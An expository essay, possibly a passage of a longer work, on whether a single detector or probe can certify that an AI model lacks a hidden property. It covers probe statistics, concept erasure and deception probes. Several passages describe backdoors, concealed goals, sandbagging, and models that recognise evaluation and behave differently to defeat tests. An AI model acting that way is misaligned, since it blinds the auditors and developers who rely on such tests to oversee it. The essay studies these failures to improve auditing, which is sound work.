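# Whether a single test can certify that an AI system lacks a hidden property

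## What it means to certify that a model lacks a property

A certificate of absence is a claim that an AI model lacks a named property, stated with its scope, assumptions and error rate. The property is hidden, meaning that the model's ordinary behaviour does not show it. It may be a concealed goal, a backdoor (behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off), an ability that the model withholds during testing, or knowledge that its developer tried to remove. Developers want such certificates before they release a model, and auditors and regulators want them because they would otherwise have to take the developer's word.

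The evidence comes from a detector, which is any procedure that examines a model or its output and returns "flagged" or "clean". A single-probe test relies on one detector, whether it examines the model's internals or only its answers. A detector produces a false negative, or miss, when it returns "clean" for a model or output that has the property, and a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags one that lacks it.

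A flag can be more conclusive than a clean verdict. If an auditor follows up a flag, finds the secret trigger and watches the backdoor fire, then the model has a backdoor, and no later clean test changes that. A clean verdict could mean either that there is nothing to find or that the detector missed it. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) documents such misses in a text detector that searches the written reasoning of language models for signs of a hidden instruction. The paper compares the detector's verdicts with labels on 120 reasoning traces from seven models. Every flag was correct, so checking only the flags would not have revealed that the detector passed as clean between 27% and 33% of the traces that did contain such signs, depending on which set of labels one uses. The sample deliberately mixed flagged and clean traces, so the miss rate in ordinary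 use could differ.

### Reading activations and reading behaviour

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from these activations. They collect examples with and without the property, record the activations for each, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart.

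The simplest kind is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum. If h₁ to h_d are the activations for one token at one layer, then

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where the weights w and the offset b come from training. The probe returns "flagged" if the score exceeds a chosen cut-off, the threshold. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to learn what the middle layers of a network do; they found, for instance, that classes become easier to separate linearly the deeper one goes. Using a probe to certify absence requires an extra inference, from a classifier that fails to a property that is not there.

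Early researchers fairly readily took low probe accuracy as a sign that the network does not represent the property, or at least not usefully. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) collects statements to this effect from 2017 and 2018. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives two possible explanations for low accuracy, either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it.

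A more powerful probe is less likely to miss a property, but its success is weaker evidence that the model has that property. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomised labels, so that a probe could only do well by memorising. The gap in performance between real and randomised labels tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. A powerful probe's success may therefore reflect the probe more than the model. Even success without memorising only establishes a correlation, since a probe can learn to predict a property that is of no use to the model in its own task.

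In a behavioural test, the tester sends prompts and scores the answers without examining the model's internals. This works on models that outsiders can reach only through an interface, but it detects only what the prompts bring out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this as a fundamental limit. Testers have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out the best a model can do, and a model that failed a task may later succeed with extra training or better tools.

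### Where to put the threshold

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags at a stated threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, up to 100% if the detector flags everything, but it also raises false alarms because the scores of true and false cases overlap.

Many papers instead report the AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random true case above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but not very helpful for a certificate, since every clean verdict depends on a particular threshold. If the scores of true and false cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 detects about 75% of true cases at the threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate, but only 50% at the threshold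 that gives a 1% rate.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts that users send to Google's Gemini models. Such a request is a property of a prompt rather than a hidden trait of a model, but the trade-off between false alarms and misses works the same way. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as misses. This weighting is sensible for a monitor that covers millions of innocent users, but an auditor certifying that a property is absent has nearly the opposite priorities and should not use that threshold.

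Their results also show that a lot depends on how a probe combines its scores across tokens. The probes below were trained only on short prompts. In the long prompts, whole code repositories surrounded the request.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, peak of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
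| Non-linear, highest-scoring tokens (20 readouts) | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Non-linear, best short window of tokens (the selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The plain linear probe averaged over tokens, so a short harmful request surrounded by harmless code had little effect on its score. It missed nearly all long attacks, and its results on short ones did not show this weakness. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead fixed the misses but flagged four in five harmless long prompts. A better design avoided most of this trade-off, but the selected probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

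### How much a clean result should change one's mind

The weight of a clean verdict depends on what one believed beforehand. Write π for the prior, the probability that the model has the property before anyone tests it, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives

P(property | clean) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the probability of a miss. The bottom adds the probability of a correct clean verdict.

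If 100 of 1,000 models have the property, the prior probability that a given model has it is 10%. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of the 100 and misses 20. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 45 of the 900 models without the property and clears the other 855. Of the 875 cleared models, 20 have the property, or about 2.3%. If the sensitivity is only 20%, the detector misses 80 models, and about 8.6% of the 935 cleared models have the property. That is close to the 10% prior, so the auditor learns very little from a clean result.

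Flags deserve some suspicion too. The better detector raised 125 of them, and only 80 were right, which is 64%. Other priors move all of these numbers:

| Prior | After a clean verdict, 80% sensitivity | After a clean verdict, 20% sensitivity | After a flag, 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 64% |
| 50% | 17% | 46% | 94% |

The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* reports that, after a negative result on one common questionnaire, the chance of at-risk drinking was 2% in a population where 10% drank at that level, and 4% where 20% did.

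When a trait is rare, the chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the test's false-alarm rate, so a flag needs confirming. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, a positive result is certain to be correct. If its false-alarm rate is one in 13,000, a positive result has a 4.9% chance of being correct.

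Doctors can learn from surveys how common risky drinking is, but nobody has a comparable figure for concealed goals in AI models, and the 10% above is only an illustration. An auditor can instead report the factor by which a clean verdict multiplies the odds, (1 − s)/(1 − f), and leave the prior to the reader. In the worked example this factor is 0.21 for the better detector and 0.84 for the worse one, where 1 would mean no evidence at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bases an account of safety testing on this ratio. A high hit rate alone therefore doesn't make a clean result strong evidence. If a procedure flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a clean result divides the odds by nine. If it flags 85% of safe ones instead, a clean result divides them by only 1.5.

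### Sensitivity is an estimate

Auditors can't take a probe's sensitivity as given, as medical statisticians often can with a diagnostic test. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* assumes that the sensitivity is reliably known and puts all the uncertainty into the prevalence, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity as inherently stable. The linear probe that missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones had a different sensitivity for each population of cases, so an auditor who quotes one number has to say which population it came from.

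Even within one population, a detector's sensitivity is estimated from a finite trial. A detector with true sensitivity s catches ten out of ten known positives with probability s¹⁰, which equals 5% when s is about 0.74. Ten out of ten therefore supports only a sensitivity of at least 74%, with 95% confidence. In the worked example, a sensitivity of 74% leaves a 2.9% chance that the model has the property after a clean verdict, whereas taking the observed 100% at face value would leave zero. To raise the lower bound to 95%, the detector would have to catch 59 out of 59.

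If N trials produce no failures, the general formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − δ^(1/N), where 1 − δ is the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing controllers that learn by trial and error, uses this bound to show that about 45 runs without a failure certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

No one has a collection of 59 models that developed a concealed goal by accident, so researchers train model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted property, and measure the detector on those. Kaur calls such a reference a positive control and argues that without its measured detection rate, nobody can tell how much evidence a clean result provides. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build these controls but almost never publish the rate. When they do, the bound applies only to models that resemble the model organisms, and natural cases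 may not.

### The rule of three

Many tests count failures among a single model's outputs, rather than treating the whole model as the unit. The standard tool for these tests is the rule of three. If n independent random inputs produce no failures, the model's failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This follows because a model that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for any n above 30 to fellow surgeons who were reporting zero complications.

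Three hundred clean trials put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, Kaur computes a bound of 0.57%, or one failure in 174. This bound is useful, but it is far from zero. It is consistent with a backdoor that fires on one input in a million, and a popular model might receive a million inputs in a morning.

Kaur is partly defending benchmarks against people who think a clean run is worthless, and I would keep that part of the argument.

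The strength of the evidence from 520 prompts without a failure depends on how common the failure would be. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, this result divides the odds of the higher rate by nearly 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it divides them by only about 1.3, which is barely evidence.

The rule rests on assumptions that AI tests often break, most importantly that the trials resemble deployment. A test that finds no failures on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on failures under another, because all the failures might come from inputs that are rare in the test but common in use. Kaur compared two adversarial benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks.

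The trials must also be independent. Benchmark writers tend to produce groups of similar prompts from a few templates, and a model that passes one prompt in a group will probably pass the others. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's correction reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the actual sample size.

The tester also has to fix n in advance. Someone who wants to keep testing until the bound is low enough needs a different kind of bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), for example, gives an upper bound on the chance of a previously unseen failure. This bound stays valid throughout testing, so the tester can stop once it drops below a target. Like the fixed-n bound, it covers only inputs drawn from the evaluation distribution.

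Finally, the test has to detect the failures that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any "zero events" claim how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the detection was. If a detector catches only half of failures, 300 clean trials bound the failure rate at 2% rather than 1%.

### Three sources of error

All of this arithmetic describes sampling error, which arises because the tester saw only a finite number of cases, which may differ by chance from the rest. Testing more cases shrinks this error at a predictable rate.

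Proxy error arises because the detector measures something correlated with the property instead of the property itself. Testing more cases only makes the measurement of the wrong thing more precise. For example, the averaging probe for Gemini tracked how much of a prompt looked like an attack, which on short prompts is nearly the same as whether the prompt contains one. Behavioural tests have the same problem. Testers cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they may instead check whether the model can help someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. The test score is related to the danger, but a model that does badly on the test could still help someone build a bioweapon.

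The remaining source of error is a model that acts to defeat the test. The simplest form is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Sandbagging is easier for a model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested. Some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Such a model undermines the usual defences against the other errors. If a test's sensitivity was measured on models that have the property but don't try to hide it, that figure overstates the chance of catching a model that does. Extra prompts add little if the model has made a single decision to behave well on all of them, and for the same reason a second detector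 may miss what the first one missed.

### Absolute and relative certificates

An absolute certificate would state that the model lacks the property, however anyone looks for it, whatever inputs the model receives and however its developer trained it. A clean result from a finite test cannot support that claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* denies that evaluations can set upper bounds on capabilities, and Kaur, who defends benchmarks, largely agrees on this point. For the question of whether a model could produce a harmful output under any elicitation at all, Kaur puts the likelihood ratio of a clean run at roughly 1, however many prompts it contains. Kaur defends a narrower claim about a stated harm rate under a stated procedure.

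That narrower claim is a relative certificate, which holds for a declared class of detectors, inputs or models. For example, some methods for erasing a trait from a model's activations come with a proof that no linear classifier can recover it, but the proof does not cover non-linear classifiers. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study guarantees that a model leaks no secret on a declared set of prompts. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) limits its claim about an audit for concealed knowledge to models that nobody has trained to evade the audit.

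Even a proven relative certificate can mislead a reader who forgets that it applies only to a declared class of cases. Anyone who relies on one has to establish separately that their case belongs to that class. If a certificate covers only models that were not trained to evade detection, for example, the reader has to check the model's training history, because a model that evaded detection successfully would also produce a clean result.

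## Erased traits that one classifier misses and another finds

Concept erasure alters a model's representations so that nobody can read a chosen attribute from them. A representation, or embedding, is the list of activations a model computes for one input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, and it often encodes attributes its user does not want to know. For example, if a company screens job applications with a language model, the embedding of a CV may encode the applicant's gender. To keep gender out of the decision, the company can pass each embedding through an erasure function, which should remove the information about gender and leave everything else.

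The company then has to check that the erasure worked, usually by training a classifier to predict gender from the altered embeddings. If the classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender, the embeddings pass.

This is a single-probe test under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers have the true label for every example, no model is trying to defeat the test, and erasing one labelled attribute is much simpler than removing a body of knowledge from a language model. Even so, such tests have repeatedly indicated that an attribute was gone when it was still present.

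### An adversary at chance

An early approach was adversarial training, which trains two networks together. An encoder turns sentences into representations, and an adversary tries to predict a demographic attribute of the writer from those representations. The encoder is trained to make the representations useful for some task while making the adversary fail. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the attribute appears to be gone.

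Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic attributes from a model's representations of text. The adversary, a classifier trained alongside the model to predict the attribute, fell to chance level during training. But a fresh classifier trained on the finished representations predicted the attribute substantially better than the adversary had, on the same data. This happened across several tasks, attributes and datasets, and Elazar and Goldberg advised against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive features.

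A new classifier can find a trait that the adversary missed, probably because the encoder is trained to fool only that adversary. The adversary has to keep adjusting to a representation that changes during training, whereas the new classifier can learn from a fixed one.

In a follow-up paper, *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, found that the fresh classifier generalised poorly to new samples, even from the same domain, and had partly learned correlations peculiar to the original data. The adversary still missed information in that data, but it is less clear how much anyone could learn about the people who wrote other texts.

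In the later paper *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) remove an attribute through many small edits guided by a nonlinear probe. Every eight rounds, they replace the probe with one trained from scratch, because a new probe can find what remains after the edits have removed the easiest signal.

### What LEACE guarantees

Retraining the probe makes a miss less likely but doesn't prove that the trait is gone. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) instead proved that a whole class of classifiers must fail to find the erased trait.

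Suppose the attribute A is 0 or 1, a share p of the examples has A = 1, and the representation X has the average μ₁ in that group and μ₀ in the other. The covariance between the two is then

Cov(X, A) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average. If it is zero, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A convex loss is a penalty whose curve bends upwards, such as squared error or the logistic loss that researchers normally use to fit linear probes. The literature calls this property linear guardedness.

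A linear score is a weighted sum, so groups with the same average representation also have the same average score, m. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over each group is at least the loss at m. Replacing every score with m therefore never increases either group's average loss, so the linear classifier does no better than a constant score.

The simplest way to equalise the averages uses the label of every example:

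new X = X − (μ₁ − μ₀)(A − p)

LEACE moves the two groups towards each other until their averages are equal. The standard version learns from labelled data which direction to remove (only one for a two-valued attribute), then applies the same transformation to every new representation without needing labels. Of all linear maps (with an offset) that give zero covariance with the attribute, it makes the smallest average squared change to the representations.

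LEACE thus provides a relative certificate, with linear classifiers as the declared class.

### Two rings

A small example shows how much this certificate leaves open. Take eight points in a plane, four in each class:

| Class | Points | Average | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner ring | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Outer ring | (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) | (0, 0) | 4 |

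Both classes have the same average, so the points' covariance with the class label is zero and LEACE would leave them unchanged. A logistic probe fitted to them gives every point the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. But a classifier that thresholds x² + y² at 2.5 gets all eight right.

The example also shows that a straight line can still be more accurate than a constant guess. Only two points, both outer, lie beyond the line x + y = 1.5. Labeling those two "outer" and the rest "inner" gets six of the eight points right, while a constant guess gets four. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Equal averages only prevent a linear probe from improving on a constant guess in the losses people use to train such probes.

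### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

Real embeddings need not look like rings, so how much a nonlinear classifier can recover after LEACE has to be measured. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied this on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". They computed embeddings with CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, four widely used image encoders.

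Each experiment by He and colleagues used a pair of labels, one for the task that the embeddings should still support and one standing in for a sensitive attribute to erase. They fixed 100 pairs before the main experiment and kept the 85 that had enough images of every combination. They did all their exploratory work on a fifth of the people and did not use the rest until the end. To prevent any classifier from succeeding by recognising a face, they fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained the attacking classifiers on a second and tested them on a third.

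The attackers were logistic regression, which is linear, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the four encoders' averages over the 85 pairs.

| Test on the erased embeddings | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on LEACE's own fitting data | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear attacker, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
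| MLP attacker, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The seemingly perfect result in the first row confirms only that the software ran correctly. LEACE equalises the group averages on its fitting data, so an optimally fitted linear probe must score 0.5 on that data for every pair and every encoder, whatever else the embeddings contain.

The small excess in the second row is sampling error. LEACE estimates the averages from a finite sample, so they differ slightly for new people. According to He and colleagues, the remaining squared difference is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples.

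More data would not help with the third row. The linear probe measured whether the group averages differ, which is a proxy for whether the embedding reveals the attribute. Given one face with the attribute and one without, the MLP ranked them correctly nearly nine times in ten. The MLP was barely tuned, so a determined attacker could probably do better. But CelebA's labels describe traits plainly visible in a photograph, and encoders may represent subtler traits less strongly.

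### Leakage among people with the same task label

Even a perfect nonlinear attacker can't show how much the embedding itself reveals about an attribute, because the attribute may be partly predictable from the task label. Smiling raises the cheeks, and in CelebA the labels "smiling" and "high cheekbones" are more strongly associated than any other pair in the study. Someone who knows only that a person is smiling can guess fairly well whether that person has high cheekbones.

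He and colleagues put a number on this. If β is the difference between the share of smiling faces among people with high cheekbones and the share among people without, the task label alone gives an AUROC of

1/2 + |β|/2

For this pair β is 0.684, so guessing the attribute from the label alone reaches 0.842. No method of erasing the attribute can prevent that guess if the recipient is allowed to know who is smiling.

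Conditional leakage is what the embedding reveals beyond what the task label does. To measure it, He and colleagues gave the attackers the task label and scored them only on comparisons between faces with the same label, such as two smiling faces, so the label couldn't help tell them apart. After LEACE, the better of the two attackers still reached an AUROC of between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder. With shuffled labels, it would rarely have exceeded 0.523 by chance.

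The altered embeddings retained between 91.5% (MAE) and 97.3% (DINOv2) of the conditional leakage in the unaltered ones. Leakage here is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5.

Most of what remained was nonlinear. With CLIP embeddings, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached only 0.579, and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of pairs. But LEACE can itself create this linear part.

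Suppose a linear score for smiling averages 1 for smiling faces and 0 for the rest, regardless of cheekbones, and that 80% of people with high cheekbones are smiling, compared with 20% of everyone else. The average score is then 0.8 for people with high cheekbones and 0.2 for the others. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. The only way to equalize them and still separate smiling from unsmiling faces as well as before is to lower the score by 0.6 for people with high cheekbones relative to everyone else. Smiling faces with high cheekbones then score 0.6 lower on average than other smiling faces, so the score can be used to predict cheekbones among smiling faces, which was not possible before.

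He and colleagues prove in general that when a task and an attribute are associated, a representation that keeps a linear signal for the task cannot linearly guard the attribute both overall and within each task group.

On CelebA, the overall and conditional audits differed by only about 0.003 in AUROC on average, because most pairs were weakly associated. An MLP without the task label had already exposed the problem. Chest X-rays gave a more serious result. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 images from a New Zealand hospital, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are strongly associated (β is about 0.77).

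The erased X-ray embeddings passed two common audits. The linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as it must. The best attack without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings seemed to add nothing. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still identify those with a tube, at an AUROC of 0.771. The erasure had disrupted the ranking of patients with different diagnoses, which lowered the overall score and hid the remaining information about the tube. This result covers a single pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

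LEACE also cut the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, though an MLP lost only about 0.02. He and colleagues propose a variant that erases the attribute separately within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the linear classifier's loss, raising its AUROC to 0.865, but left the nonlinear conditional leakage about the same (0.767). Another published defence, which subtracts the average effect of the attribute from each embedding, increased the leakage. It raised an MLP attacker's conditional AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unaltered embeddings.

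*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also tests erasure, on text and images, and reports that low linear leakage overall does not generally imply low leakage within task classes. The paper therefore claims only improvements at a given level of linear leakage, not that the concept is gone.

### Testing with several kinds of classifier

This should not surprise people who work on nonlinear erasure. They respond by erasing more thoroughly and testing more widely, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) do in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

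Their method trains an encoder to turn the original representation into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the original from the code and the attribute's value. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training also penalizes statistical dependence between the code and the attribute, using a measure called HSIC. Unlike covariance, HSIC is zero only if two variables are fully independent, at least when computed on the whole population.

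For their main results, Simai and colleagues attacked the code with a five-layer MLP, the strongest probe in their search. They then tried a four-layer MLP, an RBF-SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier. An RBF-SVM is a support vector machine that draws smooth curved boundaries based on the similarity between examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels each example by a vote among the most similar training examples, so it assumes very little about the shape of the boundary.

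The natural comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common value. The first dataset below contains short biographies, and the other two contain tweets, where the race label is a proxy based on dialect.

| Dataset and erased attribute | Majority baseline | MLP | RBF-SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, gender | 53.7% | 55.63% | 54.30% | 56.80% |
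| DIAL-Mention, race | 50.1% | 52.90% | 56.00% | 57.30% |
| DIAL-Sentiment, race | 63.1% | 64.10% | 63.80% | 62.40% |

These results are far better than LEACE can achieve against nonlinear attackers. Most accuracies are within about three points of the baseline, and the worst is about seven points above it.

On DIAL-Mention, an auditor using only the MLP would have reported an excess of 2.8 points, while one using nearest neighbours would have reported 7.2. On DIAL-Sentiment, nearest neighbours did worst and fell below the baseline. No classifier family was the most sensitive in every case, so an auditor could not have known in advance which one to use.

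A code can carry information about a trait even when a classifier's accuracy stays at the baseline. In DIAL-Sentiment, about 37% of tweets have the less common race label. If a code split the tweets into two halves, with that label on 45% of the tweets in one half and 29% in the other, the best guess in both halves would still be the more common label. Accuracy would stay at the 63% baseline, but the AUROC would be about 0.59. The reported accuracy can therefore fail to show this kind of leakage even if the classifier has learned the pattern perfectly.

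Simai and colleagues also chose their runs in a way that somewhat favours the method. They scored each run against the strongest of three MLPs, which is strict, but they trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best balance of usefulness and leakage. A user who trains the eraser once may get a worse balance.

They also ran a test that doesn't depend on any classifier. They computed HSIC between the code and the race label on new data, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values chance would produce. They repeated this on 20 separate samples at each of three sizes. If the code and the label were independent, about one sample in 20 would show dependence by accident.

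| Tweets per sample | DIAL-Mention, samples showing dependence | DIAL-Sentiment, samples showing dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The original embeddings failed in all 20 samples at every sample size. Erasure reduced the measured dependence by a factor of at least 84 on one dataset and 67 on the other, but did not remove it completely. An auditor with 1,000 tweets would have found no dependence in any of the samples, while one with 5,000 would have found it in at least half of them. On DIAL-Sentiment, the larger samples revealed dependence even though every classifier in the table was within a point of the baseline.

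The results from the three extra classifiers are evidence that the attribute is now hard to recover with common tools and the available data, but they do not establish that it is absent. The independence test indicates that some of it remains.

### Zero mutual information and what it costs

The strictest standard does not refer to classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines erasure as perfect when the mutual information between the erased representation Z and the attribute A is zero, or I(Z; A) = 0. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. It is zero only if the two are independent, in which case no classifier can use Z to predict A better than a constant guess.

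The two rings satisfy LEACE's condition because the covariance between a point's position and its class label is zero. The mutual information between them is still one bit, the most that two equally common classes allow, because a point's distance from the centre determines its class.

Perfect erasure limits how useful the result can be. Let X be the original representation and H(X | A) the uncertainty about X that remains once one knows A. Because the erasure function has access only to X,

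I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

With perfect erasure, the first term on the right is zero and the second is at most H(X | A), so the erased representation retains at most H(X | A) bits of information about the original.

With eight equally likely points, X carries three bits. Each class has four points, or two bits, so a perfect eraser can keep at most two of the three. In this example, an eraser can reach that limit by keeping each point's direction from the centre and discarding its distance. The bound rests on idealised assumptions, including a finite set of possible representations, and for some datasets no eraser can attain it.

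Erasing a trait often removes information that someone needs. Professions differ in their share of women, so removing all information about gender must also remove some information about profession. On the biographies, a classifier could identify the profession from the original BERT embeddings about 80.5% of the time. After Simai and colleagues erased gender until a probe could identify it only about 56% of the time, profession could still be identified about 74% of the time. With the strongest earlier method, at the same level of gender leakage, accuracy on profession was about 61%, even when the method was given the profession labels. Replacing every embedding with random numbers would reduce the mutual information to zero, but it would also remove everything useful.

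The standard is hard both to meet and to check. Simai and colleagues prove that, if the attribute is independent of the rest of the content, their method erases it perfectly when the decoder rebuilds every original exactly and the code is fully independent of the attribute. They state that training guarantees neither condition. Mutual information is also hard to estimate from a finite sample, as *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes, so in practice an auditor has to rely on tests like the ones above.

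Someone who knows how a trait was erased can also undo the erasure. In an experiment on toxic language, Simai and colleagues altered a language model's internal states with an earlier method, which matches the average and spread of toxic states to those of non-toxic ones. Newly trained probes then identified toxic prompts with 71.3% accuracy, no better than the prompt's topic alone allows. When the researchers used the method's formula to reverse the alteration, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unaltered states.

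A representation can have zero mutual information with an attribute and still help reveal it to a reader who has other information. He and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips, one for the task label and one for the attribute, with a representation that records only whether they match. The representation alone reveals nothing about the attribute, so the erasure is perfect by definition, but anyone who also has the task label can work out the attribute with certainty. He and colleagues prove that when a task is associated with the attribute, some leakage of this kind is unavoidable as long as the representation remains informative about the task. Even a certificate of perfect erasure therefore has to state what else the reader is assumed not to know.

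## One detector for many kinds of deception

Deception is much less clearly defined than an attribute like gender, which researchers can label in their data and try to erase from a CV. A model that invents a source and a model that fails an exam on purpose are both deceiving someone, but it isn't obvious that they share anything a single probe could detect.

Developers would like such a probe because a lie and an honest mistake may be the same sentence, so text alone is often not enough to distinguish them. If the model's activations differ between the two, a probe could detect the difference on every answer using little compute.

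### Training on instructions to lie

Much of the later work starts from the instruction-pair probe, a detector that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers feed the model a plain factual sentence, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", twice, as if it were the model's own reply. The two runs differ only in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one run, researchers instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a deceptive one.

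The researcher records the activations at each token of the reply except the last five. This cuts the sentence off at about "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes it true or false, so the probe can't simply learn to recognise false sentences. The researcher then trains the probe, a logistic regression, to predict from these activations which prompt the model received. The probe scores a new answer by averaging over the answer's tokens.

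Because the words are identical in both runs, the probe can only learn what the prompt changes. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this as the intent to deceive. A more cautious reading is that the probe learns the effect of an instruction to deceive, because the model did not choose any of the words in the training examples.

Even so, the early results were good. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites a figure of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that the model deceived spontaneously in the test scenarios, so the probe had carried over from instructed lies to uninstructed ones. But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and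 Parrack and colleagues later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

### Two thousand probes

To find out which parts of the recipe matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They varied the pair of system prompts, the facts in the training sentences, and the layer and tokens that the probe reads. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and did the same on the larger Llama model.

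| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the training sentences | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice (for example, they tried only three layers on Gemma). Still, the wording of the two prompts clearly matters far more than the topic of the sentences.

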